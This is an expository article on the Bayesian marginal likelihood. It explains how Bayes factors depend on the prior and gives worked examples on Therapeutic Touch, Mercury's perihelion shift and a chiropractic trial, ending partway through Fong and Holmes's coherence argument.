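# The marginal likelihood as a test of the prior: whether its sensitivity to the prior is a merit or a defect

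## What the marginal likelihood is and how the prior enters it

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a statistical model gave to the observed data before the data came in. Many authors call it the Bayesian evidence, or just the evidence. Bayesian statisticians use it to compare models. Other things being equal, the data support whichever model gave them the higher probability. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, used this idea from 1935 onwards to build a method for testing scientific theories, and in the early 1990s David MacKay used it to choose between neural networks.

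The evidence depends heavily on the prior, the distribution an analyst puts on a model's unknown quantities before seeing the data. Two analysts can start from different priors and end up with practically the same fitted model, yet report evidence that differs a hundredfold. Some statisticians think a test of a prior should be this sensitive to it, while others think the sensitivity makes the evidence unfit for comparing models. A separate disagreement is over whether the evidence is a good guide to how well a fitted model will predict new data.

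### Prior, posterior and the two predictive distributions

Take a model $M$ with unknown parameters $\theta$, and observed data $y$. The likelihood, $p(y \mid \theta, M)$, is the probability of the observed data at each possible setting of the parameters. The prior, $p(\theta \mid M)$, spreads probability over those settings before the data arrive. Bayes's theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over settings after the data:

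$$p(\theta \mid y, M) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)}{p(y \mid M)}.$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood. It is the average of the likelihood over the prior:

$$p(y \mid M) = \int p(y \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta.$$

Someone who only wants to estimate $\theta$ can mostly ignore this number, since it doesn't vary with $\theta$ and serves only to make the posterior integrate to one. It matters once there is a second model to compare. (Not everyone likes the name "evidence" for it. Loredo and Wolpert (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, avoid the word on the grounds that the data are the evidence, and the marginal likelihood is just a likelihood for a whole model.)

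A model with a prior also implies predictions before any data are observed. If we repeatedly draw a value of $\theta$ from the prior and then a data set from the model at that value, the data sets follow the *prior predictive distribution*. The marginal likelihood is the height of that distribution at the observed data $y$. Drawing $\theta$ from the posterior instead gives the *posterior predictive distribution*, which describes predictions for new data after $y$ has been observed.

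A model that spreads its probability over too many outcomes tends to lose to one that doesn't. *Bayesian model choice*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, illustrates this with two dice. Someone picks either a 10-sided or a million-sided die, rolls it and reports a 5. The probability of a 5 is 1/10 with the first die and 1/1,000,000 with the second, so the report favours the 10-sided die by 100,000 to 1. A 5 is as likely as any other number on the million-sided die, but each number has very little probability because there are a million of them.

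### The Bayes factor, and two different things called "prior"

The 100,000 is a Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods on the same data. It converts the odds between the models before the data into the odds after them:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid y)}{p(M_0 \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid M_1)}{p(y \mid M_0)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_0)}.$$

The last term, the prior odds, is easy to confuse with the prior on the parameters. The prior odds express how plausible one model was relative to the other before the data were seen. They are not part of the Bayes factor, so a reader who thinks a model far-fetched can apply sceptical odds to a published Bayes factor without redoing the analysis. The arguments about sensitivity to the prior concern the prior on a model's parameters, which is inside the integral. Changing that prior changes the Bayes factor itself, and no choice of prior odds removes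 this dependence.

In *Bayes Factors* (1995), the standard review of the subject, Kass and Raftery reproduce a verbal scale from Jeffreys. A Bayes factor against a null hypothesis of 1 to 3.2 is barely worth mentioning, 3.2 to 10 is "substantial", 10 to 100 is "strong" and anything above 100 is "decisive". They offer these labels as rough descriptions, since odds can already be understood in terms of betting.

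One model's marginal likelihood means very little by itself. When data are continuous, it is a probability density, so its size depends on the units. Suppose the data are 100 lengths in metres. Re-recording them in centimetres divides the density of each by 100, which lowers every model's log marginal likelihood by $100 \ln 100$, or about 460. The difference between any two models does not change. This is why Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, say that a marginal likelihood is meaningful only relative to another evaluated on the same data. The comparison is invalid if an analyst drops an outlier for one model and keeps it for the other.

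Multiplying a prior by 7 leaves the posterior unchanged, because the 7 cancels between the numerator and the denominator of Bayes's theorem, but it also multiplies the marginal likelihood by 7. Widening a prior can have a similar effect. The height of a bell-shaped prior near its middle is proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is its standard deviation, so a prior ten times wider is about ten times lower there. If the data confine the parameter to a small region near the middle, both priors are nearly flat across that region. The posterior then hardly changes, while the marginal likelihood falls by about a factor of ten.

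This also explains why the evidence needs a *proper* prior, one whose total probability is one. An improper prior, such as one that is flat over all real numbers, has infinite total mass and implies no prior predictive distribution. Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026) point out in *Stochastic Bayes factors* that such a prior includes an unspecified constant, so the Bayes factor depends on the value chosen for it. Analysts who want to say little about a parameter can instead use a vague prior, which is proper but spread over a much wider range than the data support.

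### One hundred observations

A simple example with a free parameter is a normal distribution with an unknown mean $\mu$. Take $n = 100$ independent observations with known variance 1, and suppose their average $\bar{y}$ is 0.3. The null model $M_0$ fixes $\mu$ at 0. The alternative $M_1$ leaves $\mu$ free and gives it a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, or $N(0, s^2)$. The average lies $z = \sqrt{n}\,\bar{y} = 3$ standard errors from zero, which gives $p = 0.003$ in a conventional significance test.

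The Bayes factor takes only a few steps to derive. The likelihood of the 100 observations splits into two pieces:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} N(y_i; \mu, 1) = h(y) \times N(\bar{y}; \mu, 1/n).$$

The piece $h(y)$ depends only on how the observations scatter around their own average. It doesn't involve $\mu$, so it appears unchanged in both marginal likelihoods and cancels from their ratio. What remains is the density each model gave to the average. Under the null, $\bar{y}$ has distribution $N(0, 1/n)$. Under the rival, $\bar{y}$ is the true mean (variance $s^2$) plus independent sampling error (variance $1/n$), so its distribution is $N(0, s^2 + 1/n)$. Dividing the second density by the first gives the Bayes factor for the rival:

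$$B_{10} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + ns^2}} \exp\left[\frac{z^2}{2} \cdot \frac{ns^2}{1 + ns^2}\right].$$

In *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, Lovric (2025) studies the same set-up and gives the formula for the Bayes factor in favour of the null, which is the reciprocal of this one.

The posterior for $\mu$ under the rival is also normal, with mean $\bar{y}\, ns^2/(1+ns^2)$ and variance $s^2/(1+ns^2)$. Putting in three values of $s$ gives:

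| Prior s.d. $s$ | Posterior mean | Posterior s.d. | Bayes factor for the rival | Probability of the rival at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2970 | 0.0995 | 8.6 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.3000 | 0.1000 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.3000 | 0.1000 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

From the top row to the bottom, the estimate of $\mu$ moves by 0.003, about three hundredths of its standard deviation, while the Bayes factor falls 95-fold. With the same 100 observations, the prior with $s = 1$ yields substantial evidence against the null on Jeffreys's scale, and the prior with $s = 100$ yields strong evidence for it (11 to 1).

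The 95 is itself a Bayes factor. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, use the fact that Bayes factors multiply along a chain of models. Multiplying the factor for $s = 1$ over the null by the factor for the null over $s = 100$ gives the factor for $s = 1$ over $s = 100$, which compares two models that differ only in the prior.

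Widening the prior can also raise the Bayes factor. At $s = 0$ the rival is identical to the null and the Bayes factor is 1. As $s$ increases, the Bayes factor rises to a peak of about 18 at $s \approx 0.28$, then declines, passing 1 again at $s = 9.00$ (Lovric calls this the flip point) and approaching zero as the prior widens without limit. An analyst who picks $s \approx 0.28$ because it gives the peak is doing empirical Bayes, which means choosing the prior's settings by maximising the marginal likelihood on the same data.

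### Three readings of the log evidence

It is usually easier to work with the natural logarithm of the evidence, measured in nats. It has three equivalent interpretations. Each draws attention to something different, and people who disagree about the evidence often have different interpretations in mind.

The log marginal likelihood is a **prior predictive score**, the log of the probability the model assigned to the data in advance. In the example, the null gave the average of 0.3 a density of 0.044. The rival gave it 0.380 with $s = 1$, 0.040 with $s = 10$ and 0.004 with $s = 100$. None of these is especially high. The null put nearly all its probability on averages within 0.2 of zero, and the observed average fell outside that range. The rival with $s = 100$ put less than 1% of its probability on averages between −1 and 1, which left little for 0.3 or any value nearby.

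A free-parameter model can also score low because its prior is concentrated far from the data. With a prior of $N(5, 1)$ on the mean, the Bayes factor against the null would be about 0.00016. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, meaning that the data fall where the prior predictive distribution put little probability. A low score alone doesn't show whether a prior was in the wrong place or just very wide.

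**As best fit times an Occam factor.** Suppose the posterior has a single reasonably narrow peak at $\hat{\theta}$. Then the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width, and Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, write the result as

$$p(y \mid M) \approx p(y \mid \hat{\theta}, M) \times \frac{\text{width of the posterior}}{\text{width of the prior}}.$$

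The ratio of widths is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor. It lowers the evidence of a model when the data rule out most of the many settings its prior allowed. In the example, the data are $e^{4.5} \approx 90$ times as probable under the best-fitting mean of 0.3 as under a mean of 0. The ratio of posterior to prior standard deviation is exactly $1/\sqrt{1 + ns^2}$, the term in front of the exponential, which is about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the three priors. Multiplying by 90 gives 9.0, 0.90 and 0.09, close to the true Bayes factors. The small gap at $s = 1$ (9.0 against 8.6) arises because that prior is not quite flat around the data.

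The approximation leans on the posterior having a convenient shape, which it often lacks in large models. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, get rid of this requirement by rearranging Bayes's theorem:

$$\log p(y \mid M) = \log p(y \mid \hat{\theta}, M) - \log \frac{p(\hat{\theta} \mid y, M)}{p(\hat{\theta} \mid M)}.$$

This holds exactly for any model with a proper prior, taking $\hat{\theta}$ as the peak of the posterior. They call the last term *flexibility*, which measures how much denser the posterior is than the prior at the fitted value. For the three priors it is 2.35, 4.61 and 6.91 nats, while the fit relative to the null is 4.50 nats each time. So practically all of the change in the Bayes factor across the priors comes from the flexibility term.

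Hu and McEwen (2026) note in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* that the prior's influence on parameter estimates typically fades as data accumulate, but its influence on the evidence doesn't. This influence on the evidence grows with the number of parameters. One of their test problems has ten parameters, each of which the likelihood constrains to a width of 0.0002. Narrowing the prior on all ten from a standard deviation of 1 to about 0.03 barely changes the posterior, because both priors are far wider than the likelihood. But the evidence rises by a factor of about $10^{15}$, because each parameter contributes a factor of about 32.

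**As a running total of predictions.** The probability of the whole data set is also the probability of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In logs this chain rule becomes a sum:

$$\log p(y_{1:n} \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M).$$

Each term scores a forecast of one observation made from the ones before it. Fong and Holmes (2019) note in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the total does not depend on the order of the observations, and they use this to connect the marginal likelihood with cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting. Kass and Raftery like the forecasting interpretation because it makes the log Bayes factor the difference between two models' total forecast scores, which is meaningful even under misspecification, when no setting of either model's parameters matches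 the process that produced the data.

The sum also shows where in the data a prior gains or loses. The first forecast uses the prior alone, and every later one uses a posterior. In the example, the prior with $s = 1$ beats the prior with $s = 100$ by 4.56 nats in total. If the first observation is 0.3, its forecast accounts for 4.24 of those nats, because the wide prior spread its probability over values in the hundreds. The other 99 forecasts contribute 0.32 between them. After one observation, the wide prior's posterior has a standard deviation of about 1, and from then on its forecasts are almost as good as the narrow prior's.

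### Two questions about the example

Whether the drop from 8.6 to 0.09 is a fair assessment of the priors may depend on what the analyst meant by them. Taken literally, the prior with $s = 100$ gives the true mean a more than 99% chance of being over one unit from zero. An analyst who believed that made a poor prediction, and a score that didn't reflect this would be hard to defend as a test of the analyst's beliefs. But many people choose $s = 100$ to convey that they have no firm view about the mean. They would be surprised to learn that they had made a claim about it, let alone one that could turn evidence against the null into evidence for it.

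The other question is about generalisation, meaning how well a model fitted to the observed data predicts new data from the same source. This is usually measured by the average log probability the model gives the new data. After the 100 observations, the model with $s = 1$ predicts the next one with a normal distribution of mean 0.297 and variance 1.010. With $s = 100$, the mean is 0.300 and the variance is the same to three decimals. The two densities differ by less than 1% for any value within two units of 0.3. Somebody could accept the factor of 95 between these priors as a fair judgement of what each predicted in advance, and still ask whether it is any guide to how well each predicts observation 101.

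## The case that a test of a prior should depend on the prior

A hypothesis with free parameters gives no definite probability to any data until those parameters have a prior, so testing the hypothesis against data also tests the prior. If the hypothesis and prior together put most of their probability on results that didn't occur, they predicted badly, and a measure of predictive success should give them a low score even if adjusting the parameters afterwards would fit the data perfectly.

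A small experiment on alternative medicine illustrates these steps. Emily Rosa, then nine years old, tested practitioners of Therapeutic Touch, who claim to treat patients by feeling and redirecting a "human energy field" above the skin. Each practitioner put both hands through openings in a screen. Emily flipped a coin to choose one of the hands and held her own hand over it, and the practitioner guessed which hand she had chosen. In the first stage, 15 practitioners made 150 guesses and got 70 right, slightly fewer than half.

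The sceptic's hypothesis is that the hit rate $\theta$ is 1/2, which gives exactly 70 hits a probability of 0.047. The proponent's hypothesis is only that $\theta$ is above 1/2, so the probability of 70 hits depends on how far above. It is 0.037 if $\theta$ is 0.51, and less than one in a trillion if $\theta$ is 0.75. To get a single probability under this hypothesis, we need a prior on $\theta$.

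Gronau and Wagenmakers, in the Bayesian Spectacles post *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, write down priors for three imaginary proponents and compare each with the sceptic:

| Proponent | Prior on the hit rate | Bayes factor for the sceptic's null |
|---|---|---|
| From Mars, with no opinion | Beta(1, 1), flat from 0 to 1 | 7.051 |
| Conservative | Beta(10, 10), restricted to rates above 0.5 | 4.962 |
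| Optimistic | Beta(7, 3), restricted to rates above 0.5 | 26.231 |

The data favor the null over all three. Dividing one of these Bayes factors by another cancels the null's marginal likelihood and gives the Bayes factor between two proponents. The data favor the conservative over the optimist by a factor of 5.3 and over the Martian by 1.4, and they favor the Martian over the optimist by 3.7. Someone who started with even odds between the conservative and the optimist would now give the conservative a probability of 0.84.

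The Martian's prior is the widest of the three, yet it beats the optimist's, which favours hit rates near 0.75 and so gives very little probability to a score like 70 out of 150. A wide prior can easily beat a narrow one concentrated far from the observed hit rate, though it loses to a narrower one concentrated roughly around that rate.

Gronau and Wagenmakers wrote the post to answer a claim by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig, who said in 2017 that the data cannot falsify a subjective prior, because the analyst has to fix it beforehand and doesn't mean it as a testable statement about future observations. Their reply is that a prior is a bet on the value of a parameter, and people make bets in order to settle them against what happens. It takes a second prior to bet against, which can come from another person or from one person willing to entertain several. (Another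 post on the blog, *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, defends the same sensitivity on the separate ground that it makes the result independent of the batches in which the data are analysed.)

### When the parameters mean something

The best-known defence of prior sensitivity is the psychologist Wolf Vanpaemel's *Prior sensitivity in theory testing: An apologia for the Bayes factor* (2010). It answers the usual complaint that the prior is a nuisance, which the analyst has to supply because the parameters are unknown. Vanpaemel argues that the parameters of a psychological model are rarely completely unknown, because they stand for psychological variables about which there is often a theory. The analyst can express that theory in the prior, using its range to separate allowed values from forbidden ones and its shape to separate likely values from unlikely ones. He concludes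 that the prior is as much a part of the model as the equation is, and that a measure used to test the model should respond to it.

Suppose two theories of memory share an equation in which recall declines exponentially at some daily rate. In the first theory, forgetting is slow and the rate lies between 0 and 0.1. In the second, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Both priors are flat over their ranges. If the data put the rate very close to 0.05, the two theories have the same best fit, the same number of parameters and practically the same posterior. A measure built only from those things can't distinguish the theories, because they differ only in their priors. The Bayes factor favours the first theory by about 10 to 1, because its prior was confined to the tenth of the range where the rate turned out to be. If the rate had instead been 0.5, the data would have all but ruled out the first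 theory without counting against the second.

Vanpaemel also recommends that modellers build informative priors and then evaluate their models with measures sensitive to those priors. There is little point in working a theory into a prior if the evaluation is insensitive to that prior, and a prior-sensitive measure applied to an arbitrary prior tests an assumption nobody proposed. The Psychonomic Society's *We often know more than we think*, a digest of later work by Vanpaemel and Michael Lee, mentions asking experts in the field as one way to obtain informative priors.

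This argument depends on having a theory about the parameters. It's strong for a forgetting rate, but much weaker for the coefficients of a routine regression, where an analyst may choose a wide prior that nobody believes.

Zoltan Dienes, another psychologist, suggests basing the prior on what the theory predicts. *How Bayes factors change scientific practice* (Dienes, 2016) calls the prior on the parameters a "model" because it is meant to represent those predictions.

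Theories seldom imply a distribution of effect sizes directly. Dienes and Mclatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, point out that scientists always need auxiliary assumptions to get from a theory to a prediction. To test a theory of extraversion, for instance, they must assume that their questionnaire measures extraversion. The assumptions behind a prior, like any others, should be simple and scientifically informed. For a replication of a study that found an effect of size $E$, Dienes and Mclatchie's default prior is a half-normal distribution (the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero) with standard deviation $E$. They assume that effects between 0 and about $2E$ are plausible, and that smaller effects are more plausible than larger ones because published studies tend to overestimate effect sizes.

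Dienes and Mclatchie discuss a 2008 experiment in which 75% of people who had held a cold pack chose a treat for themselves over one for a friend, against 46% of those who had held a warm pack. The log odds ratio, a measure of this difference, was 1.26. A replication with 861 people found a log odds ratio of −0.26, slightly in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 0.14. Using a half-normal prior with standard deviation 1.26, they report a Bayes factor of 0.04, or 25 to 1 in favour of no effect.

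A second theory predicts an effect a tenth as large. Its half-normal prior has standard deviation 0.126, and the same calculation gives a Bayes factor of 0.34, or only about 3 to 1 against it. The *p*-value is 0.062 in both cases, because it depends only on the null. It seems right that the replication should count much more against the first theory, since only that theory predicted an effect the replication had an excellent chance of detecting. Other researchers may dispute the choice of $E$, and Dienes and Mclatchie welcome that, because the dispute would be about what the theory predicts.

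### Specific predictions and severe tests

The idea that a theory earns more credit for a riskier prediction is much older than this debate. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory gains support by surviving serious attempts to refute it, which are possible only if the theory rules things out. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) connect this to priors with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. If it rains on exactly those days, both predictions are correct. But there are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of thirty, so if the first theory gives each the same probability, the Bayes factor for the second theory over the first is 4,060.

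Their main example is an invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of treatment A somewhere below 50% and that of treatment B somewhere above. A specific one puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each with an "encompassing" model in which every pair of rates is equally likely. In the imagined results, a quarter of the patients recover on A and three quarters on B, which suits both hypotheses perfectly:

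| Hypothesis | Share of the encompassing prior | Bayes factor, 4 patients per treatment | Bayes factor, 20 patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 25% | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Specific | 1% | 4.37 | 16.53 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from 8 patients than the vague one gets from 40. Each hypothesis is a region of the encompassing model, and its Bayes factor is the region's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. Since a posterior probability can't exceed 1, the Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis can't exceed $1/0.25 = 4$, however many patients the trial enrols, and it is already close to 4 with 20 per treatment. The maximum for the specific hypothesis is 100.

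A wrong prediction counts more heavily against a specific hypothesis than against a vague one. If 10 of the 20 patients had recovered on each treatment, the Bayes factor would be 1 for the vague hypothesis and 0.065 for the specific one, or about 15 to 1 against. This is why van Dongen and colleagues treat severity as a property of a test's design. Before collecting data, one can calculate the average absolute log Bayes factor over the possible results. This average is larger for the specific hypothesis, so an experiment on it is more likely to be informative, whether for or against it. Once the data are in, the Bayes factor depends only on how probable they were under each of the two hypotheses being compared, and severity makes no further contribution.

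Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, develops a related criterion, under which a good fit supports a theory only if the theory could plausibly have failed. Roughly, one identifies the outcomes that have almost no probability under the prior predictive distribution, then checks whether any of them were plausible beforehand. Van Dongen and colleagues accept much of this but object to testing a theory in isolation. They want every test to include a named competitor, because data that are improbable under one hypothesis may be even more improbable under every alternative.

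Severity can be defined without priors. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defines it using error rates. In one of her examples, a plant's cooling water normally averages 150°F, and an average of 153°F would be an ecological emergency. The sample mean is 152°F with a standard error of 1°F, so the claim that the true mean exceeds 153°F has a severity of only 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues complain that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100°F. This is a little unfair, because a sample mean of 152°F is weak support for a true mean above 153°F whatever the normal temperature is. But the example does show a real difference between severity and a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, so the same data favour 153°F over 150°F by only 4.5 to 1, but favour 153°F over 100°F by an enormous amount.

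### Mercury's orbit

*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) gives the standard scientific illustration, the orbit of Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly on each orbit. By the early twentieth century, known causes explained all but about 43 arc-seconds per century of this shift (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had proposed an undiscovered planet, rings of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun and a small change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation. Each proposal had at least one quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit the observed shift. Einstein's general theory of relativity, whose only constants are the gravitational constant and the speed of light, implied a shift of 42.9 arc-seconds per century with nothing to adjust.

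For the data, Jefferys and Berger use a figure that Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer opposed to relativity, published in 1921: 41.6 arc-seconds, with an error they convert to a standard deviation of 2.0. They represent the adjustable proposals by a single "fudged Newtonian" theory, and the difficulty is to say what it predicted. Since Newton's theory was so well established, small anomalies were more believable than large ones, and the anomaly could have gone in either direction. That suggests a normal prior centred on zero. An anomaly of 100 arc-seconds would probably have come with detectable disturbances in the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars, so they take 50 as a reasonable standard deviation. Then

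$$B = \frac{N(41.6;\ 42.9,\ 2^2)}{N(41.6;\ 0,\ 50^2 + 2^2)} = \frac{0.16}{0.0056} \approx 28.6$$

in favour of relativity. Both theories are compatible with the observation. The fudged theory loses because it spread its probability over shifts from about −100 to +100, and most of that range is nowhere near 41.6.

An obvious worry is that the 50 was somebody's judgement, so Jefferys and Berger check how much it matters. With a normal prior centred on zero, no choice of width brings the Bayes factor below 27.76. They then drop the normal shape too. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and falls off on either side,

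$$B \geq 0.80\, e^{-u^2/2}\,\Big(v + \big[2\ln(v + 1.2)\big]^{1/2}\Big),$$

where $u = 0.65$ and $v = 20.8$ are the distances of the observation from Einstein's prediction and from zero, in units of the measurement error. This comes to 15. The prior that does best for the Newtonian side is flat out to about 46 arc-seconds and zero beyond, which nobody would have chosen without knowing the answer, and it still loses by 15 to 1.

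The size of the Bayes factor still depends on the prior. Giving the rival theory's prior a standard deviation of 500 would raise the factor to about 200, and a careless analyst could make relativity look as good as they liked by widening that prior further. We can be confident that the factor favors relativity here because Jefferys and Berger looked for the prior most favorable to the rival, and a single default width would not have given us that confidence.

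Lotfi and colleagues cite the Mercury comparison with approval, although most of their paper argues against using the marginal likelihood to predict generalisation. They explicitly don't count its sensitivity to the prior as a drawback. In their account, the Mercury comparison tests fixed hypotheses, each with the prior it started with. It doesn't measure how well relativity would predict after being updated on orbital data. They think the marginal likelihood is the wrong measure of how well an updated model predicts, but they accept it as a test of priors.

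### Where to put the blame for a low score

The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior, so it tests the two together. In both the Therapeutic Touch and Mercury examples, the competing hypotheses share a likelihood. All four hypotheses about the practitioners treat the guesses as 150 independent trials with a single hit rate, and both theories of Mercury use the same measurement error. The null hypothesis and relativity differ from their rivals only in putting all their prior probability on one value. Any difference in marginal likelihood therefore comes from the priors.

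That no longer works when the likelihoods differ. If one memory model has an exponential forgetting curve and another a power law, each with its own prior, a Bayes factor of 20 between them could be due to the curves, the priors or both. One would have to try each curve with several priors to find out. Somebody who agrees with Vanpaemel that curve and prior form one theory may not mind, since the theory as a whole did badly. But it's a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the prior caused the poor result.

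Comparing two priors under the same likelihood can still mislead if that likelihood is wrong. Suppose the true standard deviation of Poor's measurement had been 0.5 instead of 2.0. Relativity's prediction would then be 2.6 standard deviations from the observation, and the Bayes factor in its favour would fall from 28.6 to 4.8, even though neither theory's prior had changed. A sharp prior depends more on the noise model than a wide one does, because a small error in its prediction lowers its marginal likelihood more.

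There is also a limit to how much one experiment can reveal about a prior. Gronau and Wagenmakers concede a point made by the statistician Christian Robert, that the Bayes factor between two continuous priors on the same parameter approaches a bound as data accumulate. As the likelihood narrows around the true value $\theta^*$, each marginal likelihood becomes proportional to the prior's height there, so under mild conditions

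$$B_{12} \to \frac{p_1(\theta^*)}{p_2(\theta^*)}.$$

If practitioners of Therapeutic Touch really had a hit rate of 0.6, even an unlimited number of guesses would favour the conservative's prior over the optimist's by a factor of only about 2.4. In the normal example, the 95-fold gap between the priors with $s = 1$ and $s = 100$ is also close to its limit. If the average stayed at 0.3 through a million observations, the gap would be 96.

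All those observations concern one true value, which is in effect a single draw from the prior. A good prior will sometimes give low probability to the value that turns up, just as a good weather forecaster will sometimes see rain after giving it a 10% chance. A more thorough test of the prior needs more draws, for instance from many people who each have their own forgetting rate. The 15 practitioners might have provided such draws, but Gronau and Wagenmakers ignore differences in ability between them for simplicity.

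The Bayes factor can also favour a poor prior, because it only compares models with each other. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor* warns that the better of two models may still be terrible. In *Null hypothesis testing, estimation, and prediction*, Tendeiro, Kiers and Monden (2025) describe a "prior predictive paradox" in which the default Bayes factor for comparing two group means favours the hypothesis of a difference, even though that hypothesis, with its default prior, generates far less reasonable data than the null does. This can happen because the Bayes factor uses only the heights of the two predictive distributions at the observed data. An analyst who wants to know whether a prior is sensible should look at the rest of its predictions too.

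Finally, the argument depends on the prior being a prediction. Someone who had seen Poor's figure could write down a Newtonian prior concentrated entirely at 41.6 arc-seconds, and it would beat relativity by 1.24 to 1. Nobody would be impressed, because that prior has predicted nothing. Gronau and Wagenmakers draw the line at using the data to pick a prior and then using the same data again to draw conclusions with it. They want the comparison only to report which prior predicted best. (Choosing a prior's settings by maximising the evidence crosses that line, and has to be judged by other standards.)

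Requiring the prior to predate the data would be too strict, though. Astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly for decades when Einstein published his theory in 1915. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Howson argues that it has a straightforward Bayesian solution. Dienes also denies that the timing of a theory relative to the data matters in itself. The anomaly supports relativity because the theory's figure of 42.9 follows from constants measured elsewhere, so Einstein could not have adjusted it to fit Mercury. Few priors in psychology are so tightly constrained, so registering a prior before collecting the data is useful because it lets readers check that the results did not influence it.

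## Whether a score can ignore the prior and stay coherent

The case for a prior-sensitive score has so far depended on the prior being meant as a prediction. In the Bayesian Spectacles post *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, argues that a method for comparing models must be sensitive to the prior to be coherent, meaning that it gives the same answer whether the analyst takes the data all at once, in batches or one at a time. If he is right, even people who don't mean their priors as predictions need a prior-sensitive method to stay coherent.

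### Ten results in two batches

Wagenmakers's example is an invented trial of chiropractic treatment for neck pain. The trial has ten pairs of patients, matched on how much pain they report. One patient in each pair gets the treatment and the other a sham, and the pair counts as a success if the treated patient ends up with less pain. The null hypothesis sets the success rate at 1/2, and the alternative gives it a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The trial produces five successes and five failures.

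Any particular sequence of ten results has probability 1/1,024 under the null. A sequence with five of each outcome has probability 1/2,772 under the uniform prior, so the Bayes factor is 2.71 in favour of the null.

Now suppose the five successes came first. Five straight successes have probability 1/32 under the null and 1/6 under the uniform prior, which is 5.33 to 1 against the null. Since the full data favour the null by 2.71, the five failures have to favour it by 2.71 × 5.33, or about 14.44. They do, as long as the analyst updates the prior on the first batch before scoring the second. Updating the uniform prior on five successes gives a beta(6,1), which puts 98% of its probability on rates above 1/2. Under this updated prior, five straight failures have probability 0.0022, against 0.0313 under the null, a ratio of 14.44.

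An analyst who went back to the uniform prior for the second batch would again get 5.33 to 1 against the null. Each half of the data would then count against the null, even though the data as a whole support it.

*A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) shows that the factors multiply in this way for any number of batches, by the same chain rule that makes the log evidence a sum of log predictive probabilities. Wagenmakers explains in Bayesian Spectacles' *Coherence Revisited* that the rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every split of the data, not just five successes followed by five failures. If the successes and failures had alternated, the uniform-prior model would never have given an observed outcome a probability as low as the 1/7 it gives a failure after five successes, but its ten probabilities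 would still have multiplied to 1/2,772.

The beta(6,1) distribution is the posterior from the first batch and the prior for the second. A score that is the same under this prior and the uniform prior would evaluate the five failures as if the successes had never happened. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, use this point against critics who object to scoring predictions made from a prior but accept scoring predictions made from a posterior.

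This shows that a coherent score has to respond to an informative prior like beta(6,1). It's less obvious that it has to punish a vague one. Most of the gap between the priors with $s = 1$ and $s = 100$ came from the first forecast, so why not leave out the early forecasts? The trouble is that the answer would then depend on which results came early. If the analyst uses the first five results only for training, the other five favour the null by 14.44 when the successes came first, but by 1.44 when successes and failures alternated. (Fong and Holmes propose a score with a training phase that averages over such splits, and concede that it gives up full coherence.)

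### Why only the log predictive probability works

Fong and Holmes prove that, within a fairly broad family of scores, the Bayes factor is the only coherent way to compare models.

In their set-up, a model assigns each observation $y$ a loss $l(\theta, y)$ at each parameter setting, and it learns by multiplying the prior by $\exp(-w\,l)$, where $w$ controls how fast it learns. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the case where $w = 1$ and the loss is minus the log likelihood. To score a new observation $\tilde{y}$, the analyst averages some function $g$ of the loss over the current posterior and takes the log:

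$$s(\tilde{y} \mid y_{1:n}) = \log \int g\big(l(\theta, \tilde{y})\big)\, p(\theta \mid y_{1:n})\, d\theta.$$

The function $g$ must be positive, continuous and decreasing, so that larger losses get lower scores. The model's total is the sum of these scores as the data arrive. Fong and Holmes call $g$ coherent if this total always equals the score of the whole data set taken as one batch, for every prior, parameter space and number of observations. They prove in Proposition 1 that the only coherent choice is $g(l) = \exp(-w\,l)$. As a corollary, in ordinary Bayesian inference $g$ must be the likelihood, which makes the total the log marginal likelihood. Neither result requires any of the models to be true.

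Two observations are enough to see why. Suppose the prior puts all its probability on one parameter setting, where the observations have losses $a$ and $b$. There is nothing to learn, so scoring them in turn gives $\log g(a) + \log g(b)$, and scoring them together gives $\log g(a + b)$. For these to agree we need

$$g(a)\,g(b) = g(a + b).$$

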